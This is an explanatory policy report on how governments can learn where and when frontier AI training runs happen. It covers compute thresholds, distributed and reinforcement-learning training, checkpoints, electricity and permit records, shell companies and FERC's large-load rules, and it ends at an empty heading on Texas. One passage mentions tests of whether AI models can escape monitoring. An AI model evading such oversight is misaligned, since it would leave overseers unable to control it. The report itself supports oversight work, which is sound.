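# What governments can know about where and when frontier AI training runs are underway

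## What a government would need to know about a training run

A training run is the computation that sets the parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the billions of numbers that determine its output for each input. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, carry out the largest runs, mostly in the United States, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A frontier training run aims to produce a model among the most capable of its time. Laws usually approximate this definition with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a legal duty applies, such as to report the run, admit inspectors or stop. A government can enforce any of these duties only if it can find out that the run exists, where it is and whether it is still going.

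The policy literature calls this kind of knowledge visibility. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of three capacities that computing power, or "compute", gives to governments, along with allocation (influencing who gets to build what) and enforcement. The paper starts from compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to follow. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count, and very few factories make the advanced ones. The paper argues for visibility on the grounds that, if a firm breaks a law on safety measures during training, courts can penalize it only if somebody learns of the breach.

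To enforce an order to stop or inspect a training run, a government needs to know both where and when the run is happening. It can serve the order on a company's headquarters, but it cannot check whether the company has obeyed without knowing which data center halls hold the chips. Inspectors who arrive before the run starts will find nothing to inspect, and if they arrive after it ends, the trained model is already a file that the company can copy to other machines.

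### What the chips do

At the start of a run, the parameters are roughly random. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, the model predicts each next word, and the software measures how wrong the predictions are. The software then calculates the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error (engineers call this set of directions the gradient) and makes those changes. A large run repeats this process, called a step, many thousands of times. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes this stage, pretraining, from a second one, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well.

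Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ of them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do this, and puts the hardware behind Grok 4 at the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI uses the H100's peak performance as a unit, the H100-equivalent, to compare sites with different hardware. One H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training, so 100,000 of them would need 58 days for Grok 4 at full speed. Chips in training usually deliver less than half their peak, so a run of this size on this hardware takes several months.

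Dividing the work among so many chips also requires fast communication between them. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so engineers split it across many chips, which exchange intermediate results within every training step. Several such groups each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. They have to combine their gradients before the next step, or the copies diverge. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes exploiting this dependence by keeping chips in small pods whose outside connections are too slow for sharing gradients, so that the pods could not take part in this kind of training. A set of chips with links fast enough for one run is called a cluster.

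Running a finished model, called inference, means using chips to answer each user request without changing the model's parameters. A single copy needs far fewer chips than training the model did, perhaps a few dozen according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues, but a popular service runs many copies at once. Inference at that scale fills the same kind of building as training, with the same kind of chips.

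### What a large cluster occupies

According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), four to eight chips typically share a server, servers fill a rack, racks form pods, and a further network connects the pods across the site. The paper estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cooling cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building, or cooling towers, release the heat.

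The biggest AI data centers now draw as much power as a large city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment in November 2026. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40 percent at peak. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. The Abilene site covers 875 acres, had around 3,000 construction workers on it in July 2025 and will cost an estimated $32 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if current growth continues.

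A frontier run does not have to fill a site like these. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). On 100,000 H100s, 10²⁶ operations take twelve days at peak speed and perhaps a month in practice. A site with several times as many chips could finish within days if its operator used all of them for the run.

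### Five separate facts

It is a short slide from "there is a huge AI data center in Indiana" to "somebody is training a frontier model in Indiana". The second statement needs much more evidence than the first. Between them they contain five facts:

1. A site exists.
2. It holds AI chips.
3. A certain organisation, the tenant, uses those chips.
4. The workload, meaning what the chips are computing, is training.
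5. A particular frontier run is in progress there.

Each can be true without the next. A site can exist for a long time without working chips. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana appears in Epoch AI's data from December 2024 and still had no computing capacity in April 2026. When Sastry and colleagues were writing, most large data centers held general-purpose machines rather than an AI supercomputer.

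A government also cannot tell from the chips who is using them. Most AI development takes place on rented hardware, so the developer often owns neither the building nor the chips. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately, and they often differ. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, and Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 has three listed users. Epoch AI lists no user for a CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Assuming that an unlisted user is a famous laboratory would be a mistake, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

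Even if the tenant is a frontier developer, its chips may be serving customers rather than training models. In company figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, Google reported that inference took 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business reported that inference was 90 percent of its workload. By contrast, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most to research and development, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Company-wide figures don't show what any one building is doing, and "research and development" includes many experiments besides the runs that lead to a released model.

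The last gap, between detecting training in general and identifying one particular run, is the easiest to overlook. A large site can host many jobs at once or divide its halls among several users, and a single run may span several sites.

A government can more safely use information about a site's hardware to rule out a large training run than to conclude that one is underway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* distinguishes hardware that is incapable of a large training run from hardware that is capable but being used for something else. A government that knows the number of chips at a site and the speed of the links between them can sometimes rule the site out. If it can't, it knows only that a run is possible there.

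### An invented data center

Larkfield is an imaginary campus outside a small town in the Midwest. It has 72,000 chips in 1,000 racks of 72 and draws about 120 megawatts. Each of these newer chips does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so Larkfield has more computing power than the cluster behind Grok 4. Orrin, a developer that is also imaginary, has leased the whole campus and announced this in a press release. The government has the building permit, the utility's load agreement and the chip supplier's sales records.

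| Fact | What the government has | How fast the answer can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site exists | Permit and load agreement | Over years |
| It holds AI chips | Sales records, chillers in plain view | Over months |
| The tenant is Orrin | Press release | Over months, or sooner if Orrin sublets |
| The workload is training | Nothing | Within minutes |
| Orrin's next flagship model is in training there | Nothing | Within minutes |

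On any given day, Orrin's engineers could be using Larkfield to answer chatbot users, test a few hundred small models, put an older model through more reinforcement learning, or pretrain the flagship. In all four cases the chillers run and Orrin pays the same rent. The electricity load might differ somewhat, but high consumption alone does not identify training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulation or financial modelling on a big machine can look similar on a power meter.

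The first three facts depend on construction, freight and contracts, which take months or years to change and leave much of the paperwork with outsiders. The last two depend on which software Orrin's engineers are running, which they can change within hours. The records of what ran are held by Orrin or, at best, its landlord. Sastry and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it, and that learning this requires someone with access to the machines to monitor them and report.

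### Three tests for a source of information

A channel is any way a government gets information about sites, chips or runs. Examples include permit files, satellite photographs, developers' reports and tips from employees. Three tests help compare channels.

Completeness is the share of relevant sites or runs that a channel reveals. It is hard to measure because nobody has the full list to compare against, and the share of sites can differ sharply from the share of runs. A register that lists nineteen out of twenty large data centers still misses the most important run if that run is at the twentieth. Each omission matters a lot because frontier runs are so few. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry them out, and only once or twice a year.

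Currency is how quickly the government learns of a change at a site. How quickly it needs to learn depends on what is changing. A campus takes around two years to build, so a six-month-old record of it is still useful. A month-long training run, however, can begin and end between two quarterly reports. The later report can support a fine, but it comes too late for an order to stop the run.

The third test is whether the channel works without the developer's cooperation. A utility can hand over its load agreement even if Orrin objects, but a form that Orrin fills in is reliable only if Orrin is honest. A channel that works when a developer volunteers nothing may still fail when a developer uses deception, such as renting through a shell company or putting chips inside an unrelated factory. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a determined builder could even hide an AI supercomputer underground,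 probably at much greater cost, though they knew of no case.

Developers usually treat the amount of compute behind a model as a trade secret, for ordinary commercial reasons. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Developers do disclose some information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute and promises independent evaluators access to internal systems. A government that relied on this would know a good deal about one developer, but only while that developer chose to keep sharing the information.

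## When a run counts as underway, and where it is

All three tests depend on a run having a definite place, beginning and end, as it does in the simplest case. Orrin's engineers start pretraining their flagship model at Larkfield on 1 March, using every chip on the campus, and on 17 March they stop and keep the finished file. An official who asks on 10 March whether the run is underway there can get a plain yes.

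Few real runs are that simple. A definition that covers the rest has to start from the parameters, since they are what a run produces. Under this definition, a run begins with the first update to parameters that the finished model inherits and ends with the last update that the law counts. It is located at every site where chips compute those updates. Five situations complicate some part of this definition.

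### One run, several data centers

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centers at once, according to *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023). It kept each copy of the model inside one tightly linked group of chips and combined the copies' gradients over its own network. OpenAI staff said at the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that they had pretrained it across multiple data centers so they could use more chips than a single fast network could connect. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between its new site in Atlanta and one in Wisconsin, so that both could work on the same training run.

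When a training run is split between sites, the distance between them adds little delay. A thousand kilometres of fibre delays a signal by about five milliseconds, while one training step of a large model takes seconds. The volume of data the sites must exchange is a bigger obstacle. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of gradients is two terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send over a link carrying ten terabits per second. Only a company with very good fibre can do that at every step. Researchers have also developed methods that greatly reduce the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies are merged. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used one of these methods to train a ten-billion-parameter model on machines in several countries, but that model was far smaller than frontier models.

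A training run split between Atlanta and Wisconsin is at both sites at once. An inspector in Atlanta could confirm that the chips there are training something but could not tell how big the run is, because the rest of the work is in Wisconsin. Closing the Atlanta site would not end the run, because each site holds a full copy of the parameters and Wisconsin could continue more slowly.

### Reinforcement learning

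Most of the computing in reinforcement learning usually goes into inference, in which the model generates attempts at tasks. Each attempt may run to tens of thousands of words of reasoning. Engineers often use one group of chips to generate the attempts and another to update the model's parameters, which the second group periodically sends to the first.

The machines that generate attempts can be far from those that update the model. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. Volunteers around the world generated attempts on their own machines, and a central cluster made the updates. This model was also small, but the arrangement matters for the proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to confine chips to pods with slow outside connections, because slow connections obstruct sharing gradients much more than collecting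 finished attempts.

By the definition above, the run is located where the updates happen. The sites that generate attempts also contribute to it, and their chips do the same work they would do for paying customers. A government that wants to know everything feeding a run has to ask about those sites separately.

Developers' own figures for how much computing this stage takes vary widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the further training that produced its R1 model at $294,000, about 5 percent of the roughly $5.6 million it reported for V3, the model R1 was built on. In December 2025, it reported that the later training stages for V3.2 cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much computing in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. The companies count differently, so these figures give a range but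 can't establish a trend.

Later training stages can have a large effect on a model even where they make up a small share of its training. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before those stages, was nearly identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic ran these evaluations in differing configurations, so small gaps mean little, but twelve points is not small on that scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the labs' turn to reinforcement learning.

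A government that stopped tracking a run when pretraining ended would therefore miss reinforcement learning, a stage that can account for much of what the model can do. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining alone could also encourage developers to intensify reinforcement learning.

### A paused run

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file with the current parameters and the other numbers it needs to continue. Runs routinely stop and restart from checkpoints, and a restarted run still counts as the same run. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,000 H100s, or between eight and nine a day. Most were unplanned, and many came from faulty hardware.

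A two-month pause differs from a ten-minute one only in length. As long as somebody keeps the checkpoint and could continue from it, it makes sense to call the run suspended. Until it resumes, the run's only location is wherever the checkpoint is stored, and it can resume at another site with suitable chips. This makes a stop order hard to enforce, because even if officials may be able to establish that Larkfield's chips are no longer being used for the flagship, they would have to account for every copy of the checkpoint to know that the run is over.

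Postponing the start of a run is different from pausing one, though headlines blur the two. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The public learned of this because Amodei chose to write about it. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage and describes it as a pause in the title, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) uses the more accurate word, "delay", in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining had not begun, so there was no checkpoint to guard and no run to suspend.

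### Experiments before the run, and training after release

Before training a large model for months, engineers train many small ones. They vary the data, the design and the settings, plot how the results improve with size, and extrapolate. These experiments are not part of the later run, because the finished model inherits none of their parameters. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI treat a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run, which may follow smaller experimental ones.

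Drawing the line there excludes a lot of computing. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final runs of released models. Engineers can also cross the line without noticing. If they like how an experiment is going and let it continue, the training run will have started before anyone thought of it as one.

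California's legislators dealt with this by making the law cover what a developer intends to do. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, in the wording that the California Department of Technology reproduces. The law can therefore apply to a developer from the first step of a run, months before the run passes the threshold. That is the right moment for a government that wants to act in time. But on the first day only the developer's plans distinguish a frontier run from a large experiment, and outsiders can't observe those plans.

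Developers keep training a model after its release to fix faults or add skills. California's threshold counts computing from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model could therefore cross the threshold after the public has been using it for months. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat further work by the same company as part of the same model's life. They treat another company that modifies the model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

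A model's release therefore ends its training run only provisionally. If the developer trains the model again, the run resumes wherever that training takes place, possibly at a site previously used only to serve users. If the model's parameters can be downloaded, that site could belong to anyone.

### Thresholds on runs and thresholds on clusters

Legislators have mostly avoided these puzzles by counting operations. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations per model, while the EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of models above 10²⁵. Both thresholds apply to the total accumulated over weeks or months, through pauses and across sites, regardless of where the work happened.

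A threshold for a computing cluster is based on its speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set one at a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in a single data center joined by a fast network. The cluster's owner reaches the threshold by installing enough chips, even if nobody ever trains a model on them.

The two numbers are connected by simple arithmetic. Assume that the cluster runs at 40 percent of its peak:

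- Useful speed: 0.4 × 10²⁰ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
- Time to reach 10²⁶: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With the same assumption, other cluster sizes give these times:

| Peak speed (operations per second) | Approximate number of H100s | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 29 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
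| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Larkfield, with the equivalent of 180,000 H100s, would need about 16 days for 10²⁶ operations and a day and a half for 10²⁵. The table also shows that a cluster below the speed threshold can still produce a model above the run threshold, but it takes longer, which gives a government more time to notice.

Chips perform more operations per second on lower-precision numbers. An H100 performs roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision but only half that at 16-bit. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is about 4.4, according to the commenter Vladimir Nesov in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If a threshold doesn't specify the precision, people can dispute which buildings it covers.

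The two thresholds need different evidence. An official can estimate a cluster's peak speed from the number and model of its chips, and the estimate stays valid until somebody installs more. Counting the operations in a run requires the developer's logs. Without them, an outsider has to multiply the number of chips, the time and the utilisation, and guess at least one of the three. A developer could also divide a run so that no part reaches a threshold on its own, which is a reason to count the parts together.

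### Frontier models below the line

Legislators chose the 10²⁶ threshold to cover only the largest models. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 means that many of the best models now fall below it. Radar Digital reports that the disclosure accompanied a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that computing was no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

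According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the LessWrong post that started the discussion with Nesov, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and the figure includes reinforcement learning. Both details make the disclosure more damaging to the case for run thresholds. Counting the later stages of training, as California does, would not lift these models over the threshold. Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions. The largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

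Nesov's own estimates show how hard this was to see from outside. He had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware time and changed his assumption about the number format. He follows these quantities unusually closely, so a ministry working from public information is unlikely to have done better.

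A run of this size can also be hard to distinguish from a company's other work. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had access to more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, a million H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations is less than one percent of that.

The cause is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI describes as improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability and uses it to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about fifteen months, which equals the gap between the American and European thresholds. If that rate held for the three years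 after Biden's order, a run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would achieve what would have taken about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2023. Such estimates depend heavily on which models one compares, because a wasteful model is easy to match with less computing a year later. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a run at a fixed threshold would, after three years, match one that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing.

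### What still speaks for counting operations

The main defence of run thresholds is that they make an easy first filter and were never meant to measure danger. With them, nearly every university and startup can easily see that the law doesn't apply to it, and officials are left with a short list to examine by better means. A developer can work out before a run roughly how many operations it will take. This matters in California, where the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to revise the definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department has to consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on operations does well on the first two but badly on outside verification, as Nesov's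 revisions suggest. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027.

There are also reasons to think large runs will continue to matter. Many efficiency improvements help little at small scale and more as runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with an invented technique that is equivalent to having 1.1 times the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times in a run of 10²⁵. To the extent this holds, a small developer can't get the leaders' savings by copying their methods. The leaders can also use the computing they save to train stronger models. Nesov argued that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing.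 Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require, and nobody has established that.

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. He said this was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's post, published four days later, made the 10²⁷ figure look wrong for at least most Claude models, though the concern about small firms may still be valid. A lower threshold also makes detection harder because runs near it are so short, with a large cluster passing 10²⁵ operations in a day or two.

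A government could instead regulate by capability. Anthropic proposes combining measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors with tests of what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring. This approach comes much closer to what people fear, but it is of little use for finding a run, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it and a test score doesn't show where the model was trained.

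Spending is easier to audit. Michigan's House Bill 4668 replaces the compute threshold with two spending tests, a total of $100 million over the past year and $5 million for a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, and $5 million buys roughly 4 × 10²⁴. The bill would cover training runs well below 10²⁶ operations while exempting firms with small budgets. The drawback is that accounts close long after the money is spent.

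*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log everything its chips do, in chip-hours, with the type of work, the user, the model and the data, and then publish how much went to developing more capable models. This avoids having to decide what a run is, because experiments, reinforcement learning attempts and resumed checkpoints would all appear in the log, whatever anyone called them. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6 percent, although the company would still hold the log.

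Cluster size is the only one of these measures tied to a place. It is also the least precise, since it counts chips used to run chatbots as well as chips used to train models, and a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would miss smaller clusters that could reach 10²⁶ total operations within a few months. But a cluster at the threshold, if built with H100s, needs more than a hundred megawatts of electricity, and someone has to arrange that supply long before training starts.

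## Electricity filings and building permits

Larkfield's 120 megawatts is about what 100,000 American homes use on average. A rural utility rarely has that much to spare, so the campus owner has to ask for it years ahead. The owner also needs land, a zoning decision and permission to install machines that pollute the air, and getting these leaves records at several offices.

### The paper trail of one campus

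Suppose a property company builds Larkfield and only later leases it to Orrin. The company approaches the utility before it buys anything, because it has no use for land without power. Its interconnection request specifies how many megawatts it wants, where and by when. The utility's engineers then carry out a load study, in which they add the new demand to a computer model of the grid, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and list the equipment needed to prevent the overloads. If the company accepts the cost, it signs a service agreement with the utility that sets the maximum load, the schedule for reaching it and usually a minimum payment.

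Meanwhile the company deals with the county and the state. The lead times below are rough and vary a lot between states.

| Record | Who holds it | Public? | What it contains | Months before operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interconnection request | Utility | Rarely | Megawatts, location, desired date | 24 to 60 |
| Load study | Utility or grid operator | Rarely | Lines and substations needed | 18 to 48 |
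| Land deed | County recorder | Yes | Buyer and parcel | 24 to 48 |
| Zoning application | County or city planners | Yes | Site plan, floor area, noise | 18 to 36 |
| Tax abatement | Local government or state development agency | Usually, after the vote | Promised investment and jobs | 18 to 36 |
| Service agreement | Utility, sometimes the state utility commission | In part | Maximum load, growth schedule, payments | 12 to 36 |
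| Air permit | State or local air agency | Yes | Number, type and output of generators | 6 to 24 |
| Water permit or supply contract | State agency or city water utility | Often | Daily volume | 6 to 24 |

At the price per gigawatt given earlier, Larkfield costs between $4 billion and $7 billion, far more than any ordinary warehouse or office park of its size. A county clerk who reads the promised investment in the tax file can therefore guess that the building will hold expensive chips.

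The air permit is often the best public clue to a site's size. Most data centers have diesel generators for power cuts, and the owner needs a permit before installing them. If Larkfield's application lists 50 three-megawatt generators, they can supply 150 megawatts, enough for the site's full load with some generators to spare. Virginia's environmental agency publishes a list of its data center air permits. But generator counts can mislead for sites built for training, which may have fewer generators because a training run that loses power can restart from its last checkpoint. Microsoft decided against backup generators for the AI chips at its Atlanta site, so a generator count there would badly underestimate the site's size.

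None of these offices normally asks what the chips will compute.

### Shell companies and phantom requests

The buyer on Larkfield's deed would probably be a new limited liability company with a nondescript name. In October 2024 the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulator to approve three gas power plants for a single customer that it didn't publicly name. Entergy's contract was with Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta, and the site became Hyperion. Developers also ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a project. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. In 2022 the city gave in and released figures showing that Google used more than a quarter of the city's supply.

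Utilities treat an individual customer's consumption as confidential too. Regulators in several states let them publish combined figures only for groups of at least 15 customers in which no customer accounts for more than 15 percent of the total. A 120-megawatt campus in a rural county would easily exceed that share, so the utility would publish nothing.

This kind of secrecy is less of an obstacle for a government than for a newspaper, because a regulator can order a utility to hand over a contract. The utility also probably knows who is behind a shell company, since building a substation on the credit of a firm with no assets would be risky. But officials need to know which utility to ask, and about which site.

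Electricity filings also include many sites that will never be built. A developer that wants one campus may ask five utilities for power and build wherever it gets the best offer. The Clean Energy Buyers Association told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, that developers file multiple requests to find out prices and dates. In New York, large-load proposals in the queue grew from six in 2022 to 48 at the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. In Texas, requests passed 200 gigawatts in late 2025, more than twice the highest demand the state's grid had ever met. An official with the complete Texas queue would have a list that included most of the real future sites, but no easy way to tell them from the rest.

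A developer that powers a campus entirely with its own gas turbines files no interconnection request, and one that adds a small grid connection files a request that understates the campus's power use. Turbines do need air permits, though xAI ran some in Memphis before it had one. Filings can also miss AI sites in old buildings. CoreWeave's site in Denton occupies a former bitcoin mine, so much of its power supply was there before the AI chips arrived.

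All of this assumes that developers want privacy from competitors and neighbours. A government trying to catch a state breaking a treaty has a harder task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that it focus on tracking chips through their supply chain rather than on trying to detect secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to find and distributed training could let many modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, replace one large site.

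### Permitted megawatts and present load

Larkfield's service agreement is for 120 megawatts when its first racks arrive, though the campus might draw only ten, and it is still for 120 a year later, when every hall is full. Transmission companies in the eastern United States told FERC that many data centers start well below their eventual load. The diesel permits and the site plan don't track this growth either, because they describe what the owner may build and nobody revises them as the chips are installed.

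The tenant is even harder to track. The utility's customer is the property company, so if Orrin moves out and a rival moves in, the name on the electricity bill stays the same.

The utility's own meter provides very current data. Utilities commonly record large customers' consumption every 15 minutes or so. A government with access to those readings would know within the hour that Larkfield had gone from 10 to 100 megawatts, though not what the chips were doing. The main obstacle to getting up-to-date information is therefore permission to see the readings.

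### The federal proceeding on large loads

FERC has been working on some of these gaps since 2025. It wants to stop household customers paying for power lines to data centers that never open, and to keep the grid stable when very large loads switch on and off; neither aim concerns AI safety. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard national rules for connecting large loads. On 18 June 2026, FERC instead sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, telling each to defend its existing rules or propose better ones.

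The most detailed account of what FERC wants to know is in its order to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. The *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes loads that share a connection with a power plant, which FERC is handling in a separate case. An owner couldn't avoid the definition by splitting one campus between several grid connections, because it applies to the whole site.

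FERC asks PJM to justify the absence of several rules that would produce new information:

- Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee and meet milestones, which should thin out the speculative requests.
- They would have to tell PJM about any similar request pending for the same customer.
- Once connected, they would supply hourly forecasts and telemetry, meaning automatic readings of their load.
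- PJM would be able to disconnect them remotely when the grid was in danger.

With telemetry, a single control room could see the current load of every covered site. A government could use the remote switch to enforce a stop order, if the law ever allowed it, although a site with its own turbines could keep running without the grid.

The public would see much less. FERC proposes that PJM publish the total of large loads in each pricing zone and the equipment and cost of the upgrades needed for each request, but it does not propose naming the customers. Ohio's consumer advocate had argued that the public has a right to know who they are, and senior Democrats on a House committee wanted enough disclosure to link grid upgrades to specific facilities. PJM's website could still show that an unnamed customer needs a new substation, which could help someone who knows the area work out who the customer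 is.

A less noticed part of the order may matter more for identifying companies. Some large customers guarantee a minimum payment towards the lines built for them, and FERC found that transmission owners should file these contracts with it. One such contract in Ohio was with Amazon. As more are filed, they would be the nearest thing to a federal list of who is paying for data center power, though a landlord or subsidiary could sign instead.

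FERC extended the deadlines in August, and all six operators submitted proposals between 13 and 19 November 2026. Gayed (2026) reports in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* that MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, wants to charge a $250,000 application fee. That would deter a small speculator but is trivial for a company planning to spend billions. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so the first decisions could come in January 2027, or later if it asks for more information.

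Even if FERC accepts everything, the new rules will cover only part of the country. The law firm White & Case notes that the orders bind only the regional operators, and that FERC left its wider rulemaking open for possible action elsewhere. The Pacific Northwest and most of the Southeast have no such operator. In *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*, Beveridge & Diamond expects the Pacific Northwest's main transmission agency to borrow from the results. Texas runs its own grid, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Of the three biggest campuses named at the start, only New Carlisle is in a region the orders cover. Colossus 2 is in Memphis and Stargate is in Abilene.

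### Texas's disclosure rules

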